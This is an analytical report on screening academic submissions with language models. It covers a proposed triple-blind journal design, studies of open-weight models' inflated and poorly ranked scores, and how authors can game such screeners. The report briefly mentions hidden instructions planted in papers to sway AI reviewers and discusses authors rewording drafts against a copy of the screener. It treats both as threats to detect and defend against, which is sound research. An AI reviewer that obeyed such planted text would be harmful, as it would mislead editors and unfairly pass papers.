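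Boos attributes a stricter rule to COPE, under which reviewers and editors must not use generative AI to produce reports, assessments or decisions. He cites two COPE pages for this. One of them, the 2021 document, contains no such ban, predates ChatGPT, and is a discussion document rather than formal policy. In *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review*, Vicario (2026) writes that COPE has since issued other discussion documents and position statements, but that reviewers still lack clear operational guidance. Vicario, who directs research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, proposes that nobody upload unpublished manuscripts to tools without adequate privacy protection. A well-run local model could meet that standard.

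Publishers and journals set their own limits. Elsevier's guide for reviewers, *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, allows reviewers to use AI to help with the language and structure of a report, but not to share submitted manuscripts with AI tools. *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026), the policy of the philosophy of science journal BJPS, forbids referees and editors to share any part of a manuscript with AI, including the AI-text detector Pangram. Its wording makes no exception for a model on the journal's own machine.

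European guidance is more favourable to self-hosting. The fourth edition of the European Commission's non-binding *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) calls confidentiality "non-negotiable" and lists fees, lack of openness and the use of input data among the risks of proprietary tools. According to Martel Innovate's *Generative AI*, an earlier edition recommended that research organisations consider tools they govern themselves, hosted locally or in the cloud.

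### Boos's design for a health sciences journal

Boos's proposal, from August 2026, combines local hosting, open weights and a published rubric. A paper goes through five stages:

1. A program on the journal's computers removes hidden text, file metadata and embedded code. It then removes names, affiliations, acknowledgements and contact details, and replaces self-citations with neutral markers.
2. Three open-weight models score the anonymous paper separately, using the same prompt and rubric.
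3. An automatic check applies the pass rule to their scores.
4. Three human reviewers assess the papers that pass.
5. An editor considers the models' scores and the human reports, and decides whether to publish.

Boos calls this triple-blind review because the editor does not know who wrote the paper either. The system keeps the original file encrypted and unlocks it only if the editor approves publication.

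The rubric has four criteria, each scored from 1 to 5: methodological rigour, statistical coherence, clarity and structure, and citation integrity. Boos describes what scores of 1, 3 and 5 mean. For rigour, a 1 means the study design cannot support the conclusions, a 3 means it is adequate but has notable gaps, and a 5 means it is sound and well justified. The models must explain each score before giving it. The rigour and statistics criteria mostly assess merit. A model cannot confirm that a reference exists unless the journal connects it to a database, which the design does not include, so the citation criterion is limited as an integrity check.

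A paper passes if the mean of all twelve scores is at least 3.5 and no criterion has a mean below 2. Otherwise it goes back to the author with the models' combined comments. If the program or a model finds signs of tampering, such as hidden instructions to the AI, the paper goes straight to the editor whatever its scores.

Authors choose between two policies when they submit. Under the default, the models can pass a paper or ask for revision, but they cannot make a final rejection. Under the alternative, the author agrees in advance that the models may reject the paper without any person seeing it. The models reject a paper under this policy when at least two of the three score it below 3.5 on the same criterion. The system applies this test before the pass rule.

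The following invented scores show what difference the choice makes.

| Criterion | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methodological rigour | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.33 |
| Statistical coherence | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Clarity and structure | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Citation integrity | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |

The overall mean is 4.0, and no criterion has a mean below 2. Under the default policy, the paper goes to human reviewers. If its author chose the alternative, the models reject it, because A and B both gave it a 3 for clarity. In the rubric, a 3 means that a reader can understand the paper "with effort". The choice therefore affects more than privacy, since an author who agrees to unseen rejection must also meet a much higher standard.

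The minimum for each criterion stops a paper from passing on its overall mean when it is weak on one criterion. If all three models gave a paper 5 for everything except statistics, where they gave it 1, 2 and 2, its overall mean would be 4.17. The paper would still go back, because its mean for statistics is only 1.67.

Boos requires two low scores so that one model's error cannot reject a paper. This works better the more independently the models err. Suppose each of three models has a 20% chance of giving a sound paper 3 or less on any one criterion, and that errors on different criteria are unrelated. If the models err independently, at least two will do so on a given criterion about 10% of the time, and the paper has about a 36% chance of rejection across the four criteria. If the models always agree, those chances rise to 20% and 59%. Boos concedes that open-weight models may make the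 same mistakes because they often learn from overlapping text. His list of candidates makes this more likely, because two of the three are versions of Qwen3, and those two could reject a paper on their own.

The default policy also has a gap. Boos promises that every paper will eventually reach a person unless its author withdraws it, but his routing rules don't ensure this. A paper goes back to its author every time it fails the check. Unless the journal limits how often this can happen, a failed paper can reach a person only if its author revises it until the models score it higher.

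Human reviewers see the anonymous paper and know that it passed the screening, but not the scores, the models' reasons or the threshold. Boos wants to prevent automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's earlier judgement. The editor, however, sees the models' scores alongside the human reports. A cautious journal could have the editor record a provisional decision before seeing the scores.

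It is doubtful that unseen rejection fits COPE's advice. Boos argues that there is no editorial decision, because the paper never enters the editorial process and the author might as well not have submitted it. He admits that nobody has tested this reading. But the author did submit the paper, and the journal's system rejected it without involving an editor, which is close to what COPE recommends against.

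Boos presents this design without pilot data. He calls the thresholds working values and has not measured the system's accuracy, speed or cost. He argues for keeping people in charge, citing Shen and colleagues' finding that open-weight models were too unreliable to replace reviewers. He proposes testing the system first on papers with known outcomes or planted flaws, then in a live comparison of AI-only, hybrid and human-only review.

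### What authors can do with the same model

The invented paper's author could download the three models, find the two low clarity scores, then rewrite the weak passages and rerun the models until both scores reached 4, without anyone else knowing how many attempts this took.

The attempts take little time or computing power. Another contributor to the thread that gail started used a private language model on an eight-year-old computer to generate more than a thousand bogus articles for an April Fools' website, one every 90 seconds. If scoring a draft also took 90 seconds, an author could test about 320 versions in an eight-hour night, compared with two a month if the only way to learn arXiv's verdict were to submit.

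How closely authors can imitate the screener depends on what they know:

- An author who knows both the model and the prompt can reproduce the screener almost exactly.
- An author who knows only the model has to guess the instructions. Many venues publish their reviewing criteria, so the guess may be quite good.
- An author who knows only the prompt can try it on other models. This tells the author what the venue wants, but the scores may differ.
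- An author who knows neither can still ask any popular chatbot to criticise the draft as a strict referee would. How much this helps depends on whether rewording that pleases one model also pleases another.

Keeping the weights private does little to prevent this if the public can buy access to the model. Anyone could pay to use GPT-5 while AAAI was using it, so AAAI's authors lacked only the prompts and the rest of the system. Open weights also let authors run the model without fees or usage limits, keep the exact version the venue uses, and calculate from the weights which changes in wording would raise the score, instead of relying on trial and error.

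The features that make a screener easy to audit also make it easy to predict. If a journal fixes the model, prompt and sampling settings so that anyone can repeat a result, an author with the same information can learn the result before submitting. The journal can make a single result less predictable by adding some randomness to each run, and it can record the random seed so that an auditor can repeat the run later. But a random variation of 0.2 matters little to an author who has raised a paper's average score from 3.2 to 4.2.

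### How much secrecy protects

Direct evidence is lacking, but secrecy probably slows authors down more than it stops them. It should work best at a conference with one deadline a year, because authors submit before they see any results and the chairs can change the prompt before the next round. A journal that takes submissions all year gives authors many chances to learn. They would learn quickly under Boos's design, because returned papers come with the models' reasons and rejected authors are told exactly which criteria they failed.

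Withholding these explanations would protect the screener better but would leave honest authors unable to correct a mistake or make a useful appeal. It would also go against COPE's recommendation that journals clarify to authors how an algorithm reached its result. COPE does not ask for the exact prompt, so a journal could explain its criteria and reasons without disclosing the prompt's wording. Whether it should depends partly on how much the wording reveals beyond the criteria.

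Keeping the prompt secret also favours insiders. Programme chairs, editors and the people who build the system know the prompt, and some of them submit papers or advise students who do. If one laboratory learns that the screener penalises papers without a limitations section, its members can add one, while everyone else has to find out by being rejected. Publishing the prompt removes that advantage.

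In a related argument, Tan says that closed reviewing products are available mainly to researchers at well-resourced institutions, whereas open ones can give others the same feedback at any stage of writing, as often as they need it. An open prompt that runs on a paid model only partly achieves this. At about $4 per thorough reading, twenty rounds of revision cost $80, which is trivial for some laboratories but prohibitive for some students. An open-weight model has no such fee, but its users need suitable hardware and the skill to set it up. The checker gail wanted, which the journal would run for all its authors, would come closer to equal access.

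Self-checking is a clear benefit when the model finds real faults, such as a table that reports 48 patients where the text has 84. Correcting the number improves the paper even if the author does it only to pass the screening. Integrity checks usually find faults of this kind when the research is real, but someone who has invented a study can use them to remove the inconsistencies that would have exposed it.

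Merit scores are more open to abuse because authors often cannot fix the weaknesses that lower them. Once a trial has finished, for example, its authors cannot add a control group. If the trial scores low for rigour, they might raise the score by honestly weakening their conclusions or by describing the same design in more impressive terms. A venue that gives authors access to its screener therefore needs to know which of these changes raises the score.

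## How well open-weight models tell strong papers from weak ones

Machine screening helps only if the model can tell which papers are fit for review. Researchers usually test this by having a model score papers that have already been peer reviewed, then comparing its scores with the reviewers' scores or the venue's decisions. In these tests, most open-weight models rate nearly every paper highly and barely separate accepted papers from rejected ones. Training a model for the task improves the results, and some closed models do better even without such training.

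### What counts as the right answer

The tests mostly use reviewers' scores, editors' decisions or later citations to identify good papers, but none of these measures quality directly.

A paper's review score depends partly on which reviewers it got. The acceptance decision also depends on how many papers the venue has room for and whether the paper suits it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), which compares a model's first-pass score with peer-review outcomes, points out that papers rejected by a top conference are weak by its standards but not necessarily in absolute terms. Citations take years to build up, and papers in busy subfields get more of them. Authors may also rewrite a paper between the version the model reads and the version others cite.

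To pass prescreening, a paper only has to deserve a referee's time, which is a lower standard than any of these tests use. Nearly all the papers in the tests had already been reviewed. A model that cannot tell a conference's accepted papers from its rejected ones might still recognise a hopeless paper, so the tests may understate how well a model could screen. Better evidence is hard to get because few venues publish even the papers they reject after review, let alone those they reject without review.

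### How often human reviewers agree

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave some of its submissions to two separate committees. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) report in *PaperScorer* that each committee would have rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. They estimate from one of these experiments that, in a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, even an ideal predictor would match the decision for only about 80% of them.

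Individual reviewers also disagree about scores. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, compared each ICLR 2025 reviewer's score with the average of the paper's other reviewers and found a rank correlation of 0.445 (1 means the rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated). For ICLR 2026, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between two reviewers of the same paper, which corresponds to about 0.27 between one reviewer and the average of three others. The 2026 scores are from before the reviewers discussed the papers and moved closer together, which probably explains part of the difference. A model therefore needs a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 with the average score to do as well as one more human reviewer.

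### Nine open-weight models on machine-learning papers

Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, tested only open-weight models. The test papers came from conferences held between 2017 and 2023, mostly ICLR and NeurIPS, and had reviewers' scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

In the first experiment, five models rated the ideas in 26,391 papers based on the title, keywords and abstract. Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) did best, with a rank correlation of 0.153 between its scores and the reviewers'. The correlation for Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) was almost exactly zero. At a correlation of 0.15, a model ranks two random papers in the same order as the reviewers about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

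The reviewers had read the whole paper, so the second experiment gave nine models the full text. Four of these were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models' average scores ranged from 7.56 to 8.98, whereas the most common human score was 6. The average gap between a model's score and the median reviewer's ranged from 2.1 points (OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b) to 3.4 points (Llama 3.3). The reasoning models did not consistently do better than the others.

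The models made much larger errors on weak papers. They were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that reviewers had scored from 0 to 3, and by 0.55 to 1.02 points on papers scored from 7 to 10.

Akella and colleagues take the models' small errors on highly rated papers as a sign that they assess strong papers reasonably well. But a program that gave every paper an 8 without reading it would produce nearly the same pattern of errors. It would be off by five or six points on papers that reviewers gave a 2 or 3, and by at most one point on papers they gave a 7, 8 or 9.

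This pattern is bad for a filter because the models most overrate weak papers, the ones a filter is meant to stop. A paper that reviewers gave a 2 would typically get between 6.5 and 8 from these models and pass a cut-off of 6. The models' stated confidence does not help a venue find these mistakes. When the models were given the full text, their confidence was nearly always at least 7 out of 10, whether their score was close to the reviewers' or far from it.

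Akella and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, in which they told the models that most papers should score between 4 and 7 and only 5% deserve an 8 or more. At the same time, they let the models reason for longer. The average error of gpt-oss-120b fell from 1.88 to 1.13 points on 339 papers, and that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next fell from 2.78 to 1.85 on 976 papers, with the largest gains on low-rated papers. However, lowering all the scores can reduce the average error even if the model still ranks the papers in the wrong order. The researchers say the change did not improve alignment with human judgements.

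### Correcting inflated scores

Inflated scores are a less serious fault than poor ranking, because a venue can adjust its cut-off. If a model scored every paper exactly three points too high, the venue could raise its cut-off by three points and make the same decisions as with accurate scores. Huang and Zhou measured how much a better cut-off helps.

Researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, rate the abstracts of all 11,513 scored ICLR 2025 submissions. With a cut-off of 6, it flagged only 0.5% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6. When the researchers moved the cut-off so that the model rejected 59.5% of papers, the same share as the reviewers, its agreement with reviewers rose from a kappa of 0.004 to 0.112. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. One human reviewer's agreement with the others was 0.341.

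The better cut-off helped, but the models still ranked papers poorly. No method tested on the full set was right more often than simply rejecting every paper. A venue would also struggle to find the right cut-off because models use so few different scores. In a smaller sample of 232 papers, 87 shared the highest score.

Huang and Zhou also ran two open-weight models on the smaller sample. The best rank correlation with reviewers was 0.14 for Llama 3.3 and 0.338 for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 0.422 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures can't be compared directly with Akella's, because Huang and Zhou chose papers from across the whole range of scores, and very bad papers are easier to tell from very good ones. The open-weight models also received shorter prompts for most methods, which may have affected their results.

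### The argument from later citations

Although the models agreed poorly with reviewers, Akella and colleagues argue that open-weight models could be useful for prescreening. Among papers with data on later impact, reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.14 with citations over five years, compared with 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b's scores. The model was also slightly better at picking out papers that were later among the most-cited 1% in their field. Given one such paper and one other, it would score the highly cited one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 57% for reviewers. Akella and colleagues suggest that models and people notice different aspects of a paper, so a model might find promising work that reviewers miss.

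These results only weakly support using the models as a filter. Both correlations are small, and Qwen3-Next did worse than the reviewers on the test with the most-cited 1%. Papers with five years of citations are also old enough that the models may have recognised some of them from training. Above all, the researchers chose many of these papers because they were highly cited, and a model that can rank successful papers may not be able to spot unfit ones.

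Huang and Zhou, by contrast, found that reviewers' scores tracked citations more closely than GPT-4o-mini's scores did. Across 126 ICLR 2025 papers, reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.568 with citations over 17 months, while the best of five ways of using GPT-4o-mini reached 0.380. That method, which scored five papers together, still predicted citations after the researchers controlled for reviewers' scores. It may therefore capture information that reviewers overlook, but this is one successful method out of five in a small sample.

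Even if a model predicted citations well, using it as a filter might exclude unusual work. Akella and colleagues compared reviewer and model scores with a disruption index, which is high when a paper changes the direction of later research and low when it develops existing work. Reviewers tended to give disruptive papers slightly lower scores (correlation −0.09), and the tendency was stronger for gpt-oss-120b (−0.21).

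### Transplantation papers

Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, but Shen and colleagues tested open-weight models in medicine in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026), the study Boos cited when he argued for keeping people in charge. They collected 200 papers published in 2024 and 2025, 50 from each quartile of a standard journal ranking. The models had to guess each paper's quartile without seeing the journal's name. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

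The researchers first tried different prompts and settings with Llama 3.3 on 80 papers. The best approach gave the model passages that a search program had retrieved from the full paper. They then tried this approach with Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 model. Mistral was right most often, 35% of the time in the best of its three runs. The other four were right between 25% and 32% of the time.

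The models placed 76% to 84% of papers within one quartile of the right answer, but always answering "second quartile" would achieve 75%. They mostly chose the middle two quartiles. Llama 3.3 and Mistral placed no bottom-quartile papers correctly in any run, and the best result from any model was 12 out of 50.

A journal's rank is a crude measure of a paper's quality, since strong and weak papers appear in both good and weaker journals. All 200 papers had also passed peer review, so the test contained few that a screener should stop. Still, a model that almost never uses the lowest category would not be a useful filter.

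### Newer models and models trained for the task

Developers have since released stronger open-weight models than those in these studies, but newer tests give little sign so far that rating inflation has gone away. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared models' ratings with human ratings at several conferences and found especially high ratings from Llama 3.3, Qwen3-235B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Llama 3.3's ratings were 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than the human ones. Some closed models also overrated papers, but GPT-5.4 sometimes rated them lower than people did. Qwen3.5-9B is small, so its result is weak evidence about the largest open-weight models.

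*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared two larger open-weight models with OpenAI's closed GPT-5 on 50 ICLR 2026 submissions, using the versions reviewers saw before any revisions. The table gives correlations with each paper's average human score.

| | Weights | Average for 21 accepted papers | Average for 29 rejected papers | Correlation with human scores |
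|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Open | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.62 |
| Human reviewers | | 5.18 | 3.65 | |

Both open-weight models gave almost every paper an 8, so no cut-off would have made their scores useful. GPT-5 also scored papers too generously, but it ranked them at least as well as one would expect from an additional human reviewer. The exact correlation is uncertain because the test used only 50 papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* also found that, on 60 papers, GPT-5.1 agreed with individual reviewers slightly better than they agreed with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, another closed model, did not. The open-weight models' poor results are therefore not a limit of language models in general. An open-weight model as capable as GPT-5 might do as well, but a venue would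 have to test the model it planned to use.

Training can also improve an open-weight model. Konan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on thousands of anonymous ICLR papers and the conference's decisions. Before training, the models accepted 97% to 99% of papers. After training, on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, the version that read page images matched 68% of decisions and the text-only version matched 66%. The best closed model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched 65.6%.

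The trained model's errors were also less harmful for screening than those in Akella's study. It was most accurate on the papers that reviewers had rated lowest and highest, and close to chance on those in the middle. Its confidence also indicated how likely it was to be right. It was at least 70% confident in its predictions for a third of the ICLR papers, and nearly 80% of those predictions were correct. A venue could use only the confident predictions and leave the other papers to people.

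However, the model may have learned what a successful paper looks like more than what makes the science good. A simple formula based on features such as the paper's length, references and figures matched 61% of decisions. The researchers also shrank each paper's pages into a single image, from which the untrained model could recover only about 30% of the text. A model trained on these images still matched 66% of decisions. Accuracy fell sharply on papers from 2026, so a venue would need to keep retraining the model as its field changes.

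A set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers also makes the model look more useful than it would be at a real conference. At ICLR's actual acceptance rate, the model was right only 47% of the time when it predicted acceptance and 82% of the time when it predicted rejection. If it had been used to screen submissions, it would have screened out about 31% of the papers that ICLR accepted.

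### Correctness, importance and checkable facts

A single score may hide which qualities a model can judge and which it can't. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, tested this with GPT-4o, a closed model, on finance papers presented at conferences in 2024. The model scored each paper for originality, significance, correctness and exposition, and gave it an overall score. The researchers then checked which of the 276 papers appeared in one of the top three finance journals within two years, and found that only 18 did.

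A paper whose overall score was one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to be among the 18 (about 9.4% rather than 6.5%). Scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, but scores for originality and significance did not. Giving the model a guide that tells referees to consider importance did not help. The researchers found the same split with GPT-5 and a similar one with 41 accounting papers, five of which reached a top journal.

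With numbers this small, the study could have missed a modest ability to judge importance. All the papers had also passed a conference's selection, so the study did not test how the model would handle unfit ones. But the result fits the AAAI-26 pilot, in which the system found a larger share of the planted errors in correctness than of those in significance. A venue that wants to use a model's scores should probably look at correctness separately, because Lu and colleagues found that the correctness score predicted publication better than the overall score did.

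The Bioinformatics Open Source Conference (BOSC) used a model mainly to gather facts that reviewers could check themselves. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (Ohta, Harris and Carbon, 2026) describes the conference's 2026 trial with 60 submissions. The trial used Claude Code, a programming agent that runs on Anthropic's closed models, to check whether each submission's software was available, had a valid open-source licence, was under active development and had already appeared at the conference. Claude Code also looked for signs that AI had written the code. A second program used Claude to try to install and run the software. Reviewers received the results as advice in a spreadsheet and made all the decisions.

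The program tried to build 44 of the projects. Seventeen worked and passed their own tests. Another 18 produced a warning because the test computer lacked something the software needed, such as a graphics processor or a large database. Five failed, but only one of these had broken code. The other four had dead links or did not contain software in a form the program could build. Requiring a successful build would therefore have stopped 43 of the 60 submissions, mostly for reasons that are not normally grounds for rejection at BOSC.

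Of the 28 reviewers, 17 answered a survey afterwards, and 15 of those had used the results. All 15 found them somewhat or very helpful, and ten said they saved at least three minutes per review. Thirteen found the checks of availability and licences helpful. Two noticed minor errors. Nine always double-checked the results and six sometimes did. Double-checking is sensible, but it limits how much time the tool can save.

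Ohta and colleagues attribute many of the mistakes they found to gaps in the instructions. For example, the model gave a failing score when an author had declared a valid licence but left the licence file out of the project, though the organisers had meant this to get a medium score. Ohta and colleagues suggest testing locally run open-weight models next. Checks like this may suit open-weight models better than merit scores do, but the trial provides no evidence on that.

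### Whether the author's university affects the score

A screener should give the same paper the same score whoever wrote it. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini and ten articles from *PNAS*. The researchers presented each article under 40 invented names and four real affiliations: Harvard, Stanford and a less prestigious public university in each one's state. They prompted the model to act as either an editor or a reviewer and collected 402,500 responses.

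The model scored the same article about 1% lower as editor and 0.6% lower as reviewer when the affiliation was less prestigious. As reviewer, it also recommended rejection more often (7.2% of the time, up from 6.7%), although the evidence for this increase is weaker. The rate of desk rejection, the decision closest to prescreening, differed by only 0.02 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But all these articles had been good enough for *PNAS*, and the university's name might matter more for a borderline paper.

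Shen and colleagues found no consistent advantage for prestigious affiliations in their five open-weight models. But with only 200 papers, they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the *PNAS* study. Howell and colleagues also cite an audit of nine models that found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions.

A venue can remove names and affiliations before the model reads a paper, as Boos proposes, but the model may still identify the authors. GPT-4o-mini could name the real authors for six of the ten *PNAS* articles because its training text included earlier versions or news coverage. It could no longer do so after the researchers changed the titles and abstracts. The same could happen with any paper that was a preprint before the model's training ended.

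### How many flagged papers are good

The proportion of flags that are wrong depends on both the screener's accuracy and how many of the venue's submissions are unfit. The table shows the results for 1,000 submissions, assuming the screener catches 70% of unfit papers and wrongly flags 10% of fit ones.

| | 300 unfit papers | 100 unfit papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit papers flagged | 210 | 70 |
| Fit papers flagged | 70 | 90 |
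| Total flagged | 280 | 160 |
| Share of flagged papers that are fit for review | 25% | 56% |
| Unfit papers that get through | 90 | 30 |

If 300 of 1,000 papers are unfit, three in four flags are right. If only 100 are unfit, most flags are wrong, even though the screener is just as accurate. Editors can correct these mistakes by reading every flagged paper, which still leaves them far fewer than 1,000 to read. If the venue automatically rejects flagged papers, it loses 70 good papers in the first case and 90 in the second. At the same error rate, a server that received 40,000 submissions a month, 10% of them unfit, would wrongly reject 3,600 papers a month.

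This example assumes a more accurate screener than those in the merit tests. Konan and colleagues' trained model caught 67% of the papers that ICLR rejected but also flagged 31% of those it accepted. At those rates, if 300 of the 1,000 papers were unfit, a screener would flag 418, and 52% of the flagged papers would be good. If 100 were unfit, it would flag 346, and 81% would be good. Unfit papers may be easier to recognise than papers that ICLR rejected, so a real screener could do better. An untrained model that gives almost every paper an 8 would flag hardly anything.

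The screener itself can also change the share of unfit papers. If Bichler and Gopal are right that accurate screening discourages people from submitting flawed papers, a successful screener would gradually receive fewer of them, and a larger share of its flags would be wrong. To notice this, a venue needs people to read a random sample of all its submissions, including the ones the screener lets through.

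## How authors come to write for the screener

The tests of accuracy used papers that authors had written for human reviewers. Once authors know that a language model will read their papers first, some of them will write for the model. A screener that did well in the tests may therefore become less accurate after a venue adopts it, even though the model has not changed.

### Steering, score gaming and honest revision

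Steering happens when authors change what they write or study because they expect a screener to judge it. Some steering is useful. If a screener sends back medical papers that do not state how many patients took part, authors will start to include the number, which helps everyone who reads those papers.

Score gaming is a worse form of steering, in which an author changes a paper to raise the screener's rating without changing the scientific content. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses "gaming" for any strategy that brings an unintended advantage without being dishonest or against the rules. Its example is a school that considers how many books an applicant's parents own, because this number predicts success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Their child is no better prepared, and the number of books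 soon becomes a much weaker predictor.

Authors can also raise a score in legitimate ways. An author who finds a mistake and reruns the analysis has revised honestly, whatever the motive, because the research is now better. Language help, such as correcting a second-language writer's grammar, doesn't change the research but makes the paper easier for people to read. It also removes an unfair penalty if the screener had been marking down sound work for clumsy English. But major conferences forbid hidden instructions to the model and reject papers that contain them.

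Score gaming, by contrast, usually breaks no rule. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, by Baumann, Pei and colleagues, points out that authors can disclose using AI to improve their writing and still use it to raise their scores.

### Edits that are hard to classify

One way to distinguish a revision that improves a paper from one that only appeals to the screener is to ask whether a careful human reader would learn anything true from the new version that was missing or obscure in the old one. The author's motive does not affect the answer.

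An author who revises an abstract only to please the screener can still be revising honestly, if the new version tells readers more about the work. The original abstract of a farming study might say only that the authors investigated how cover crops affect yields. If the new abstract says that yields rose by 4% on 12 fields over two summers, the revision is honest. If it calls the same work a comprehensive and rigorous framework, readers learn nothing from the change, and any rise in the score is due to gaming.

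An author may strengthen a claim if the evidence supports it. Someone who wrote that a large, well-run trial "may suggest" an effect should probably put it more firmly. If the trial had nine patients, changing "suggests" to "demonstrates" misleads human readers as well as the screener. An author who strengthens a claim beyond the evidence, when the evidence has not changed, has both overclaimed and gamed the score. One could argue that this is not score gaming because a claim is part of a paper's content, but it makes more sense to judge the edit by whether the evidence has changed.

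An added limitation can tell readers a lot or almost nothing. If a paper says that all its patients came from one hospital, which treats unusually severe cases, readers know better how far to trust the result. A statement that the findings may not apply in every setting is true of almost any study. An author who adds it because the rubric rewards limitations is gaming the score, although it does readers little harm. The tactic may well work. When Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 review 60 papers, the phrase "honest discussion of limitations and" appeared in its reviews of almost 12% of them.

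A venue cannot apply this test because it sees only the version the author submits. A confident abstract may come from gaming, habit or a supervisor's advice, and the text looks the same in each case. This makes a rule against score gaming very hard to enforce.

### Why a rewrite can pay better than more research

Authors have reason to game a score if it is only a proxy for quality, they know roughly what raises it, and changing the text is easier than doing better research. Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant", which in prescreening are the venue and the author.

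The venue moves first by announcing its rule, which gives every possible paper a verdict of +1 (pass) or −1 (fail). The author then decides whether to turn the original paper into a different version. The author's payoff is

verdict on the submitted version − cost of changing the original into it

An author gets +1 if the paper passes and −1 if it fails, so passing instead of failing is worth 2. Authors leave a paper alone if it would already pass, and change a failing one if the least effort needed to make it pass is below 2 on the same scale. The venue wants its verdicts to be right about the papers as they were before any changes.

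Suppose getting past the screener is worth $200 to an author, so each unit in the game is worth $100. An experiment that would make the paper pass on its merits costs $3,000, or 30 units, so the author will not run it just to pass. An automated rewrite costs $0.25, or 0.0025 units. Even with a 1% chance of getting the paper through, the rewrite is worth $2, eight times its cost.

A venue that expects gaming can choose its rule accordingly. Hardt and colleagues prove that it can learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently when the effort needed to make changes has a fairly simple structure. In an experiment with spam from a Brazilian social network, their rule did better than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. But such a rule relies on features that are hard to change. If every author could reach some passing text with less than 2 units of effort, any rule that passed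 one paper would pass them all. Rewriting does not yet let every author pass. It raises scores by a limited amount, so it matters most for papers just below the pass mark.

The game assumes that the author knows the rule exactly, which is nearly true when a venue publishes its prompt and uses a model that anyone can download. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies the case where people must estimate a hidden rule from examples. Hiding the rule makes gaming less precise, but Hardt and colleagues do not consider it a robust defence, because information can leak and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions.

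### When effort on the research stops paying

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, ask what happens to the research itself when appearances affect the score. In their model, reviewers properly check a paper's claims with probability *q*. Otherwise they rely on proxies, which are signs that tend to go with quality but are easier to produce, such as a small gain on a benchmark or dense technical language. A paper's score is

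S = T + (1 − q)Δ

where T is the paper's true scientific value and Δ is the error that comes from judging by proxies. If reviewers check everything, q is 1 and the score equals the true value. The less they check, the more of the error enters the score.

Each author has one unit of effort. The author spends a share *e* of it on the research and the rest, 1 − e, on making the paper look good, and chooses e to maximise

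f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

Here f(e) is what effort on the research adds to the score, with each extra hour adding less than the one before. The Greek letter γ (gamma) stands for how much effort on appearances adds when nobody checks. The author shifts effort towards whichever use currently adds more, and spends nothing at all on the research if

(1 − q)γ ≥ f′(0)

where f′(0) is the gain from the very first bit of effort on research. You and colleagues call this incentive collapse.

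For example, let f(e) = e − e²/2, so f′(0) = 1. The author then does best by spending a share of 1 − (1 − q)γ on the research, or nothing if this is negative.

| | q | γ | (1 − q)γ | Effort on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check half of papers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Writing tools make appearances twice as productive | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Submissions also double, so reviewers check only a quarter | 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.2 | None |

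A model that scores papers on their text alone does not check the claims, so it does not raise q. If authors can test their drafts on the same model, the model probably raises γ.

The condition does not depend on how reliable a venue's scores have been so far. You et al. conclude that a prestigious venue can look healthy after its authors' incentives have shifted. This is plausible because papers now under review reflect work that their authors began a year or more ago.

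They go too far, however, in calling collapse the "default structural destiny" of peer review as AI-written claims multiply. In their model, polishing and research compete for the same effort, and the tenth hour of polishing adds as much as the first. But an author can spend a year on careful research and still run an automated rewrite of the paper in an afternoon, and ten rewrites are unlikely to bring ten times the gain of one. The model also leaves out the harm to an author's reputation if other researchers fail to reproduce a published result, as may happen. A milder outcome seems more likely, in which most authors do much the same research as before and then rewrite their papers, while a few skip a control experiment because better wording will get them past the screener anyway.

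### How companies changed their reports for machine readers

Some of the best evidence that writers adapt to machine readers comes from finance. Companies listed on US stock markets must file annual and quarterly reports, and investment firms use programs to read them. Automated downloads of these reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

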